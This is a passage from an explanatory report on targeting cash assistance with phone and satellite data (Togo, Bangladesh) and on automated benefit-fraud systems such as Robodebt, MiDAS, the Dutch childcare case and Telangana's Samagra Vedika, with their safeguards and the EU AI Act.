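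With an economy-wide trigger, workers would have no individual decisions to appeal. Companies facing the tax could argue in court or in Congress that a recession had caused the fall in employment. Legislators could change the threshold or, as in Alaska, leave a formula in law without following it. Politicians might also pressure the people who produce the figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

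## Using machine learning to find people in need

An economy-wide trigger determines when payments begin, but a government that wants to pay only people in need still has to find them. Interviewing every household is slow, and some families' circumstances change before officials finish. Machine learning offers a faster method that uses phone records or satellite images instead of door-to-door visits. A flexible model that can search hundreds of variables for patterns replaces the regression used to estimate need.

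### From phone records to a ranking

Using machine learning to find people in need works much like an ordinary proxy means test. As *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* explains, researchers match phone or satellite data to survey measurements of wealth, train a model on the matches, and use it to predict wealth in places without surveys.

Suppose a country has five million phone users, and interviewers ask 5,000 of them what they consume. Phone company records give several hundred measures of each user's activity, such as how often they call at night, how many people they contact and how many phone masts their calls pass through. A machine-learning model finds which combinations of these measures go with low consumption among the 5,000. It then estimates consumption for all five million, and the government pays those with the lowest estimates.

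The studies below mostly use gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A tree might first separate people who use mobile data from those who don't, then divide the second group by how much they travel. In an ordinary regression, travel would carry the same weight for everyone unless an analyst specified otherwise. A gradient boosting model trained on a thousand variables and only a few thousand people can also fit coincidences in the data, so researchers test it on people they left out of the training.

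Models that use satellite images predict the average wealth of people living in a small square of land, so everyone there gets the same score.

### Novissi, the founding case

Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, began the Novissi programme on 8 April 2020, weeks after its first COVID-19 cases. Lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth. The government did have a voter list from late 2019 that recorded each voter's home area and occupation.

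*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme at first paid informal workers, such as street vendors and taxi drivers, in and around Togo's capital, Lomé. People registered by dialling a code on any basic phone and entering their voter number. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months, through accounts on their phones. Roughly 510,000 people received payments without meeting an official.

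The government then wanted to work with the charity GiveDirectly to reach poorer people in the countryside. It used satellite estimates of wealth to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. To rank people within them, researchers surveyed 8,915 phone users in September 2020 and trained a model on their phone records from the previous seven months. There was enough money for the poorest 29% of those who registered.

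Aiken and colleagues compared this rule with others in the 100 cantons and in a simulated national programme. The table shows each rule's exclusion error, which equals its inclusion error because every rule selects 29% of people.

| Selection rule | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
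| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (large areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
| Random selection | 70% | 71% |

The phone model reduced exclusion error by 4% to 21% in relative terms compared with the geographic rules. The 21% reduction was a fall from 67% to 53%. The model's exclusion error was 9% to 35% higher than that of methods that need a full household register, but Togo had no such register. The proxy means test in this comparison also used fresh data, so a test used in practice would probably have done worse.

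A rule that paid farm workers first did nearly as well as the phone model in the 100 cantons and slightly better nationally. It needed only the occupations on the voter list and a survey showing which occupation was poorest. Machine learning helped most where people lived in similar places and did similar work, because simple categories don't distinguish well between them.

The 53% figure has two weaknesses. The phone survey did not measure consumption, so the researchers judged poverty with a proxy means test that explained only 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. The figure also covers only people who already used a phone.

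Many people never registered, so the algorithm could not select them. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model selected 61% of the poor people in the phone survey who had a voter card and had registered. If poor voters registered at the average rate, the programme reached only about 18% of them (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61). The rural budget also covered only about 60,000 people, or 11% of voters in those cantons, so even perfect selection would have left out about three-fifths of the poorest 29%.

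*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested whether phone data could identify the extremely poor households targeted by an existing programme in Afghanistan. It found the phone model nearly as accurate as survey measures of wealth and consumption. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports AUCs of 0.68 for phone data, 0.71 for consumption, 0.73 for assets and 0.78 for phone and survey data combined.

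### Against a questionnaire and the neighbours

The most useful later test took place in Cox's Bazar, in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly paid 22,000 households about $300 each in 2023. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of finding the poorest 21% of households and checked each against a detailed consumption survey of about 5,000 households. One was a phone model, which used 1,578 measures of phone use. In another, the community method, 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood met to identify its poorest households.

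| Method | Exclusion error | Extra cost per household screened | Share of the welfare gain from perfect selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proxy means test | 48% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 68% | about $0 | 45.1% |
| Community meeting | 74% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Random selection | 79% | not estimated | 32.6% |

The phone model's accuracy was closer to that of a lottery than to that of the proxy means test. One reason is that the programme covered a small area where most households were fairly similar. The Togo figures also exclude households without a usable phone number, while the Bangladesh study ranked them last. The meetings favoured widows and widowers more than the other methods did, so residents in Bangladesh, as in Indonesia, may have considered more than consumption.

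The last column accounts for screening costs, using Hanna and Olken's welfare function. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test would have left $229 for each recipient, compared with $236 under phone selection. The extra $7 could not make up for the many more mistakes that phone selection made.

In Togo the result was narrowly reversed, with the phone method achieving 68.1% of the gain from perfect selection and the proxy means test 65.7%. The budget was about the same as in Bangladesh, but there were twice as many households to screen, and the phone model was more accurate.

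What decides the matter is the budget per household screened, including households that will get nothing. If a programme has β dollars per household screened, spends k of them on screening and pays a share c of households, each recipient gets:

(β − k) / c

Suppose a questionnaire costs $4 per household, the median in published studies, and the programme pays 21% of households. With a budget of $10 per household, the questionnaire uses 40% of the money, and each recipient gets $29 instead of $48. With a budget of $100, it uses 4%, and each gets $457 instead of $476.

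If a proxy means test uses a $4 questionnaire, phone-based selection does more good than the test when spending is below about $15 per household screened on the Bangladesh results, or below about $51 on the Togo results. With a $1.25 questionnaire, these thresholds fall to $4 and $31. At the $4 price, the proxy means test would be the better choice in 66 of 95 countries, which spend more than $51 per household on cash assistance. Phone-based selection would be better in the ten that spend less than $15. In the other 19, the better choice depends on how accurate the phone model is.

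Bangladesh's own cash programmes typically have budgets of $10 million to $300 million and 41 million households to screen, or about 25 cents to $7 per household. Phone-based selection looks attractive for a single programme of that size, but a register built from a questionnaire can serve several programmes for several years, as Indonesia's does, which lowers the questionnaire's cost to each.

### Satellite images instead of interviews

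The case for interviews is even stronger when payments are large. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* tests satellite data in Togo, with the goal of reducing extreme poverty to 1%. The model sets payments using only 64 numbers that summarise the satellite images of each location. This costs 24% less than the smallest equal payment to everyone that would meet the goal, but 18% more than payments based on household surveys.

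Asking every household the eligibility questions would cost $16 million and save $272 million in payments. Those figures imply a programme of about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly $750 per household, far above the thresholds at which phone-based selection is the better choice. Using both kinds of data would reduce the cost of payments by another 6%.

A map can also accurately predict an imperfect measure of poverty. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tests maps that predict an index of assets from phone and satellite data. The models find much of the poorest group on that index, but the index picks out only 17 of the 25 areas that a separate poverty measure ranks as poorest. Accuracy also falls when the test withholds whole areas from training instead of scattered locations. This version is harder, and it is more realistic because governments most need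 maps of areas they haven't surveyed.

### Better algorithms on the same data

Novissi changed both the data and the algorithm, so we can't tell from its results how much the algorithm contributed. The Bangladesh study isolates the algorithm's effect by fitting several models to the same 45 household traits. Ordinary regression had an exclusion error of 49%. LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights and drops unhelpful variables, had 48%, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had 52%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

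Flexible models do better in some other tests. Yamin compared models on surveys from nine African countries, using the squared distance between each household's income after payments and the poverty line. Payments based on ordinary regression achieved 14.6% of the improvement possible with perfect information, while those based on gradient boosting achieved 20.7%. Ordinary regression achieved 24.5% when the payments allowed for its margin of error, so changing the payment rule helped more than changing the algorithm.

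*Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) reports a larger gain in Indonesia, where exclusion error fell from 28% to 20%. The model was compared with standard machine learning rather than ordinary regression, and it also used information about neighbouring districts. The intended group was the poorest 40%, which is easier to find than the poorest fifth.

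There is a limit that no algorithm can pass. If y is consumption and x is everything the model knows about a household, the variation in consumption has two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | x]) + E[Var(y | x)]

A better algorithm can estimate more closely how average consumption differs between households with different traits. But without new information, no algorithm can predict how consumption varies among households whose traits are identical. Suppose 100 families give the same answers to every question, but half live on $45 a month per person and half on $85. Any model must give them all the same score, so with a cut-off of $60, it will either pay 50 families that are not poor or miss 50 that are.

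Most models can miss sudden losses of income, which barely affect the traits they use. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* compares ordinary regression with three machine-learning methods for estimating national poverty rates. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3% to 54.5% between two surveys, but models using the usual traits predicted 34% to 43%. Adding indicators that change quickly, such as whether a family had recently eaten meat or sugar, raised the regression's estimate to 53.3%. The machine-learning methods offered little further advantage.

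Questions about what a family ate last week suit an anonymous survey better than a benefit application, since nobody can check the answers. Phone records are harder to fake, and they change from day to day. Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model on changes in phone use to find the people whose consumption has dropped the most. This could help people who have just lost a job, but the Togo study did not test it.

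*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simplified model that when a programme reaches very few people, adding places can do far more good than ranking people's need more accurately. However, the extra places require more money unless each recipient gets less.

### Models that age

In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) ask how often a government should update a poverty model. Using repeated surveys from six countries, they estimate that a proxy means test covering 30% of households starts with an error rate of about 37%, which rises by 1.7 percentage points a year. Governments typically wait five to eight years between updates, and after six years the error rate would be about 47%.

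Old information about households did roughly three times as much damage as old weights in the formula. Updating that information means interviewing every household again, which costs about $31 million in the median country, compared with $1.3 million for a new sample survey to re-estimate the weights. Even so, the researchers calculate that most programmes should update both every one to three years.

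Phone records update automatically, but the link between phone use and poverty changes, for example when people switch from texts to mobile data or a company alters its prices. In Togo, using a model about 18 months old raised exclusion error by 5 to 7 points, with the larger increases when the phone records were also old. This cancelled most of the advantage over geographic rules. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so they could not be scored from the old records.

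A model's accuracy in one year is a poor guide to its accuracy in the next. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years*, a paper on an international contest to estimate poverty, concludes that choosing the right model can be as hard as building one. The remedy is to run a new survey shortly before each round of payments, as Togo did in 2020.

### People who learn the rule

Anyone who learns that heavy phone use counts against them has a reason to use their phone less, or to keep a second SIM card for everyday calls. A trader who stops calling customers in order to qualify could lose income. Novissi avoided this problem in its rural phase because the model used phone records from before registration opened. That protection works only once, since people will know about the rule the next time.

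A complicated model is harder to game than a simple one. People could easily manipulate a ranking based on phone spending, and such a ranking was much less accurate in Togo. But a complicated model's decisions are hard to explain, and European data protection law, for instance, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Neither the Togo study nor the Bangladesh study tested a defence against gaming.

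In Bangladesh, people were 35 percentage points less likely to say that selecting recipients using phone data was fair than to say the same of selection through community meetings. The comparison is rough because the researchers had explained very little about the phone method, and the two payments differed greatly in size and timing.

Phone records also show where people go and whom they contact. In Bangladesh, the researchers gave the phone companies code that calculated the 1,578 measures for people who had agreed to take part. They then worked with anonymous data on a government server and never handled the raw records. A national programme would need the same information about everyone it screened.

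### Unequal errors and people without phones

Leaving sex or ethnicity out of a model does not ensure that its errors are equal across groups, because other variables can stand in for them. Aiken and colleagues therefore checked whether Novissi's model selected each group in proportion to its poverty. If 35% of a group is among the poorest 29% of the population but the model selects only 25% of the group, the group's selection rate is 10 percentage points too low.

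Checking whether a model selects the right number of people from each group can miss serious errors, because the model could still choose the wrong people within a group. The researchers therefore also compared each person's predicted rank with their actual rank. They found no systematic disadvantage for women or any ethnic group, though accuracy varied slightly. The geographic rules produced the largest imbalances. In Bangladesh, phone-based selection was somewhat less accurate for minority households.

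The Togo audit covered only household heads with phones, so it could not detect the most obvious inequality, which was in phone ownership. In the 2018–2019 survey, 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. Novissi let several people register on one handset, which helped those who could borrow one, but each person still needed their own SIM card. More than a quarter of rural registrations came from numbers without recent phone records, possibly because people had bought a SIM card to apply. The model could not score these registrations.

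How much it matters that phone data miss households without phones varies by country. Only 4% of households surveyed in Bangladesh had no phone, and they were no poorer on average than the rest. In Togo, households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that did. Aiken and colleagues recommend using phone data to supplement household interviews and community selection. Interviewing only the people the phone model cannot score would cost less than a full census, but officials would first have to find them.

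## Using AI to check, refuse and recover benefits

Phone records and satellite images help a government decide whom to start paying. Governments also use computers to look for people who are receiving or claiming benefits they are not entitled to. These systems can refuse an application, stop a payment or issue a demand for repayment years later, and several have done so to large numbers of people who had broken no rule.

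### From a matched record to a debt

Typically, a computer compares what a claimant reported with another record, such as an employer's wage report. If a rule or model flags a discrepancy, the agency stops the payment or demands repayment. The claimant then has to show that the flag is wrong, usually by a deadline.

From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could take an unemployment claim through nearly all of these steps without staff. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by people accused of fraud, describes how the system compared the weeks in which people had claimed benefits with their employers' quarterly wage reports. If an employer had not listed wages week by week, the system spread them equally over the 13 weeks of the quarter.

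Suppose a shop worker earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other nine. The formula spread her earnings evenly over all 13 weeks, at $400 a week, so she appeared to have been working while she claimed.

MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. She had 14 days to reply by post, or 10 if she had chosen to go paperless. If she did not reply, the system found her guilty of fraud. It did the same if she denied lying but ticked "I needed the money" as her reason.

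Many people had little chance of replying in time. Paperless claimants got a generic email that did not mention fraud, and the system kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned. It also searched six years of past claims, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped receiving benefits long before.

After a fraud finding, the claimant owed the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount if the debt was $500 or more, with interest of 1% a month. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days could lose tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the case its name, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She says she never saw the questionnaire and learned of the finding only months later, when she filed for bankruptcy.

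### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

People use the term "AI" for systems that work in different ways. A fixed rule applies a condition that officials wrote in advance, so the same facts always produce the same result. A statistical risk score estimates how likely a new case is to involve fraud or error, using a model trained on past cases. A language model is trained to predict text, so it can read a letter, answer a question or draft a decision, but it can also misread a document or invent a detail.

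| System | Method | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rule | Annual income from tax records, averaged over fortnights |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | Employers' wage reports and answers to a questionnaire |
| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | Risk score, followed by decisions by officials | Details of applicants, including whether they were Dutch |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Risk score, followed by an investigation | 15 facts about each applicant |
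| Samagra Vedika, Telangana | Machine learning to match records, followed by fixed rules | Up to 30 government databases |

None of these five systems used a language model, and the two that harmed the most people, in Australia and Michigan, did not learn from data.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of the people a fraud detector flags may be eligible, as with the earlier check for false names on a payment list. If 2% of a programme's 1,000,000 recipients are ineligible, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18,000 ineligible people and 49,000 eligible ones. Of these 67,000 people, 73% are entitled to their money.

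This is known as the base-rate problem. Eligible people outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces more flags than all the real cases. If q is the share of recipients who are ineligible, s the share of them the detector catches and f the share of eligible people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are eligible is:

f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + sq]

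To cut that share from 73% to 10%, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.2% of eligible people instead of 5%. The share would also fall if officials used the detector only where they already had grounds for suspicion. In a group where 20% of people are ineligible, the detector would be wrong about 18% of those it flagged, even if it still wrongly flagged 5% of eligible people.

A wrong flag does less damage if an official checks it before acting. If investigators looked at all 67,000 cases and cleared 90% of the eligible people, 4,900 would wrongly lose their benefit. If the agency instead stopped paying anyone who failed to reply to a letter in time, and 30% of the eligible people missed the deadline, 14,700 would lose it. They would add to the programme's exclusion error, even though they had originally passed the test.

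### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and made much the same mistake as MiDAS, for longer. It took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. It then issued a debt notice to anyone who could not explain the difference.

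Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, when he claimed a benefit. Averaging gave him an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so he seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. To disprove this, he might have to find payslips from several years earlier. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who advised the inquiry into the scheme makes the same point about students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

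The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

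A public inquiry then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants reopened the case. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) says there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt claim, and the new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who accept a fixed sum should get it by March 2027, but payments based on individual losses will not start until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

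#### How often Michigan's system was wrong

Reports on Michigan often give an error rate of 93%. That figure came from a review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explains. The state finished checking the rest in August 2017, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for cases that had not gone to appeal:

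| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The agency said most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still been paid too much, but had not intended to commit fraud. The system had left them owing five times the amount they were overpaid. Others had owed nothing, because they had not earned the wages that averaging assigned to the weeks they claimed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in a batch of cases that staff had helped to decide.

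*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. That figure may be somewhat high, since the reviews reversed about 44,000 findings and some people had several. Carr reports that people lost homes and cars, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later.

Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million after the reviews. It later agreed to pay another $20 million, but only about 3,000 people could share it. The settlement excluded everyone from whom Michigan had first collected money before 9 March 2015, because of a time limit for suing the state, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the state stopped making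 automatic fraud decisions.

### Risk scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which childcare benefit applications its officials should check. The model was trained on past cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. When officials found a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, they often treated the whole claim as invalid and demanded back a year's benefit or more, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

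The score therefore influenced who came under suspicion, but the size of the debts came from officials' harsh reading of the law. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly but left the penalties just as harsh. The Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, cancelled debts and offered each parent at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* questions how much this accountability achieved.

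In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a separate Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible fraud. The court held that the system violated the right to private and family life, and noted a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants. Other European systems have used more personal information. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes one city's model that scored people on their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke.

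#### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. It used 15 pieces of information and left out sensitive traits such as nationality. The city tested it for bias before using it on real applicants. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

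Leaving out nationality was not enough, because a model trained on past investigations can learn the investigators' habits. Suppose 10% of applicants in each of two groups of 1,000 have made a serious mistake. Officials investigate 200 people in the first group and find 20 mistakes, then investigate 50 in the second and find five. A model that assumes nobody else made a mistake will learn that the first group is four times as risky, and it may identify members of that group from their housing or work history.

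Early tests found bias, and the city adjusted the model to correct it. But in a live pilot in 2023, bias returned in a different form, including against women, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund. The model was meant to reduce investigations while finding more applications to reject, but it mostly led to more investigations, and the city ended the project.

Amsterdam knew how many of the people it investigated had done nothing wrong, but not how many mistakes the model had missed among everyone else. To find out, officials would have had to investigate a random sample of applicants whom nobody suspected. That would have tested fairness better but intruded on more innocent people.

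### Mistaken identity in Telangana

In the Indian state of Telangana, a family that owns a car cannot receive subsidised food. Since 2016 officials have checked this with Samagra Vedika, a system that searches government databases for records belonging to the same person. Names and addresses often differ between databases, so the software uses machine learning to decide which records match. It then applies fixed rules to the combined records.

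Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living, lost her family's food card in 2016 and applied to renew it. Officials rejected the application in 2021 because the system had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. She tracked down the real owner and showed officials the evidence. They accepted that the algorithm had made an error but still refused her, saying that her family's income was too high. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), which describes her case, reports that the income claim was also untrue.

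Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications. Some of the cancellations predated the system, so it did not cause all of these losses. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to verify the cancelled cards in the field. They received 491,899 applications. By July they had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

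The government had said that the system linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. That figure measures something different from the 7.5%, which could itself be too high or too low for all cancelled cards. Families who knew they qualified had more reason to apply, which would make 7.5% too high. But some of them may never have heard about the review, and the officials who decided the applications had often sided with the algorithm before, which would make it too low.

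### Language models in benefit offices

Language models can automate work that fixed rules could not handle, such as reading handwritten letters and long case files. Britain's benefits department has used AI to read claimants' letters and pick out those from people who need urgent help. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a system that reads the record of an unemployment appeal and drafts a ruling for a human referee to approve.

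Nevada's officials hoped to reduce hours of writing to minutes, but the saving depends on how carefully the referee checks the draft. If a ruling normally takes three hours, and the draft takes five minutes and the referee spends two hours reviewing the evidence, the state saves 55 minutes. It can save much more only if the referee relies on the draft. In a British trial reported in 2025, 20,000 civil servants estimated that an AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure is self-reported and covers all kinds of office work, so it is weak evidence about benefit decisions.

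A language model's errors may also be harder to correct than those of a fixed rule. Robodebt made the same mistake in every case, so one legal argument applied to hundreds of thousands of people. A language model might misread one payslip in 50 with no obvious pattern. If each applicant sent in four, nearly 8% would have at least one misread (1 − 0.98⁴), and each of them would have to notice the mistake and appeal separately.

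The same technology can help people apply. A chatbot can explain an official letter in simpler words, translate it or list the documents an office wants. In the earlier example of a claim with six steps, 53% of people finished when 90% completed each step. If help from a chatbot raised the completion rate for each step to 95%, 74% would finish.

But a chatbot can give bad advice. In 2024 New York City's official chatbot told landlords that they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal there. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she does not qualify for a benefit, she may never apply, and then she has no decision to appeal.

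### Whether cheaper checks lead to more checks

An agency has to choose its cases carefully when each check takes an official several hours, but automation removes that limit. Australian officials carried out about 20,000 manual reviews a year before Robodebt, according to the inquiry's report as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The automated scheme raised unlawful debts against an average of 100,000 people a year over four years and four months, so the number of reviews must have risen at least fivefold.

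Michigan's system could search six years of old claims. A contractor had recommended automation to overcome a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. Michigan's system was therefore meant to produce more fraud findings as well as save time.

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of cheaper checks from the effect of a government's wish to save money. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments. It might have looked for more fraud even without a new computer system, though it could hardly have processed as many cases.

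David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, argues that a state that has paid for a system like Telangana's has to show that it finds enough ineligible people to justify the cost. Officials may then prefer settings that catch more ineligible people, even if those settings also exclude more eligible ones.

More frequent checks also give a detector more chances to be wrong, just as more frequent renewals remove more eligible people. But the detector would probably wrongly flag many of the same people repeatedly, such as casual workers and people with common names.

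### Safeguards and where they fail

#### Notice and reasons

Claimants cannot challenge a decision they have not heard about, and a notice that gives no reason does not help them much. Michigan notified Cahoo that her actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but did not explain why the agency thought the mistake was intentional. The state of Telangana refused to release the system's code, saying that the company that developed it had rights over the code.

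In American law, a person facing a debt for past benefits may find it harder to sue officials than one whose payments suddenly stop. In 1970 the Supreme Court ruled that a state must hold a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. But in 2023 an appeals court ruled for two Michigan supervisors sued by Cahoo and three other people. The state had not cut off current benefits for any of the four, and it had sent notices and allowed appeals before it took any money. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* shows that the court did not decide whether the notices were adequate, only that no clearly established law forbade them.

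The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australian agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules to independent experts. These measures would have quickly exposed the scheme's use of income averaging. They would have been less useful to someone who understood the rule but no longer had the payslips needed to dispute a debt.

#### Human review

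In Michigan, reviewers reversed 44% of investigators' findings, a lower rate than for the computer's findings. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and the investigators often had little to add. They could follow the same decision rules as the software, and some only clicked to record that no reply had arrived.

Telangana's officials had to supply reasons and evidence to overrule the algorithm, but not to agree with it. This gave busy officials an incentive to agree. A fairer rule would require as much evidence to remove a family as to keep it.

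Agencies can also fail to carry out a review that the law requires. A 2022 change to Australian law required an official to decide whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically. The error affected 1,009 people, according to Information Age's *Not lawful*. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reported in 2025 that the national ombudsman had found that two government departments did not take adequate steps to make the system follow the new law.

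#### Payment pending appeal

Continuing to pay people until they have a hearing protects those whom the system has wrongly flagged. In the example with 67,000 flagged recipients, suppose each gets $500 a month and an appeal takes three months. Paying everyone in the meantime would give the 18,000 ineligible people $27 million, some of which the state could recover. The 49,000 eligible people would receive $73.5 million that they would otherwise go without.

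The equivalent protection for a debt is to delay collecting it while someone is disputing it. The Australian inquiry recommended this as a general rule, but the agency's computers could not pause all debts of one type without slow manual work, according to InnovationAus' *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse*. In Michigan, workers sued because the unemployment agency had told them to repay pandemic benefits before resolving their appeals. A court gave preliminary approval to a settlement in 2024, years after the MiDAS scandal. Neither protection helps people who miss the deadline to appeal.

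#### Audits

Federal and state auditors identified many of MiDAS's faults, but their main reports came out in November 2015 and April 2016, after MiDAS had stopped making fraud decisions automatically. Some agencies do not look for bias at all. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

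An audit also needs someone with the power to act on it. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case, and the government kept using the method for everyone else. The inquiry recommended a body to monitor automated decisions and a system for publishing important tribunal rulings, which would make such a pattern easier to spot.

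### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design for human oversight. A public authority that uses one must assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell people when it is used in decisions about them. People can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that significantly affects them.

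These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay covers providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them, and gives the EU time to publish technical standards. During the delay, agencies must still support AI training for their staff and comply with data protection law. The Act's grace period gives some systems already on the market longer to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

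The Act would clearly cover a risk score like Amsterdam's. But its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt. The high-risk rules also exempt some narrow or preparatory tasks, so they might not apply to a language model that only sorts incoming documents, unless it profiles individuals.

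## Whether targeted or universal programmes last longer in politics

A programme that reaches the right people and treats them fairly can still shrink or disappear if voters no longer want to pay for it. The simulations that favour targeting hold the budget fixed, but legislators may provide less money for a programme that benefits fewer voters. If the budget falls far enough, the poor receive less than they would from a universal payment.

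Some politicians act on this belief. Gelbach and Pritchett (1997), in *More for the Poor Is Less for the Poor*, describe a 1995–96 debate over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Charles Rangel, a Democrat who represented Harlem, opposed means-testing it, while Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted to give the rich less.

### When voters set the budget after seeing who benefits

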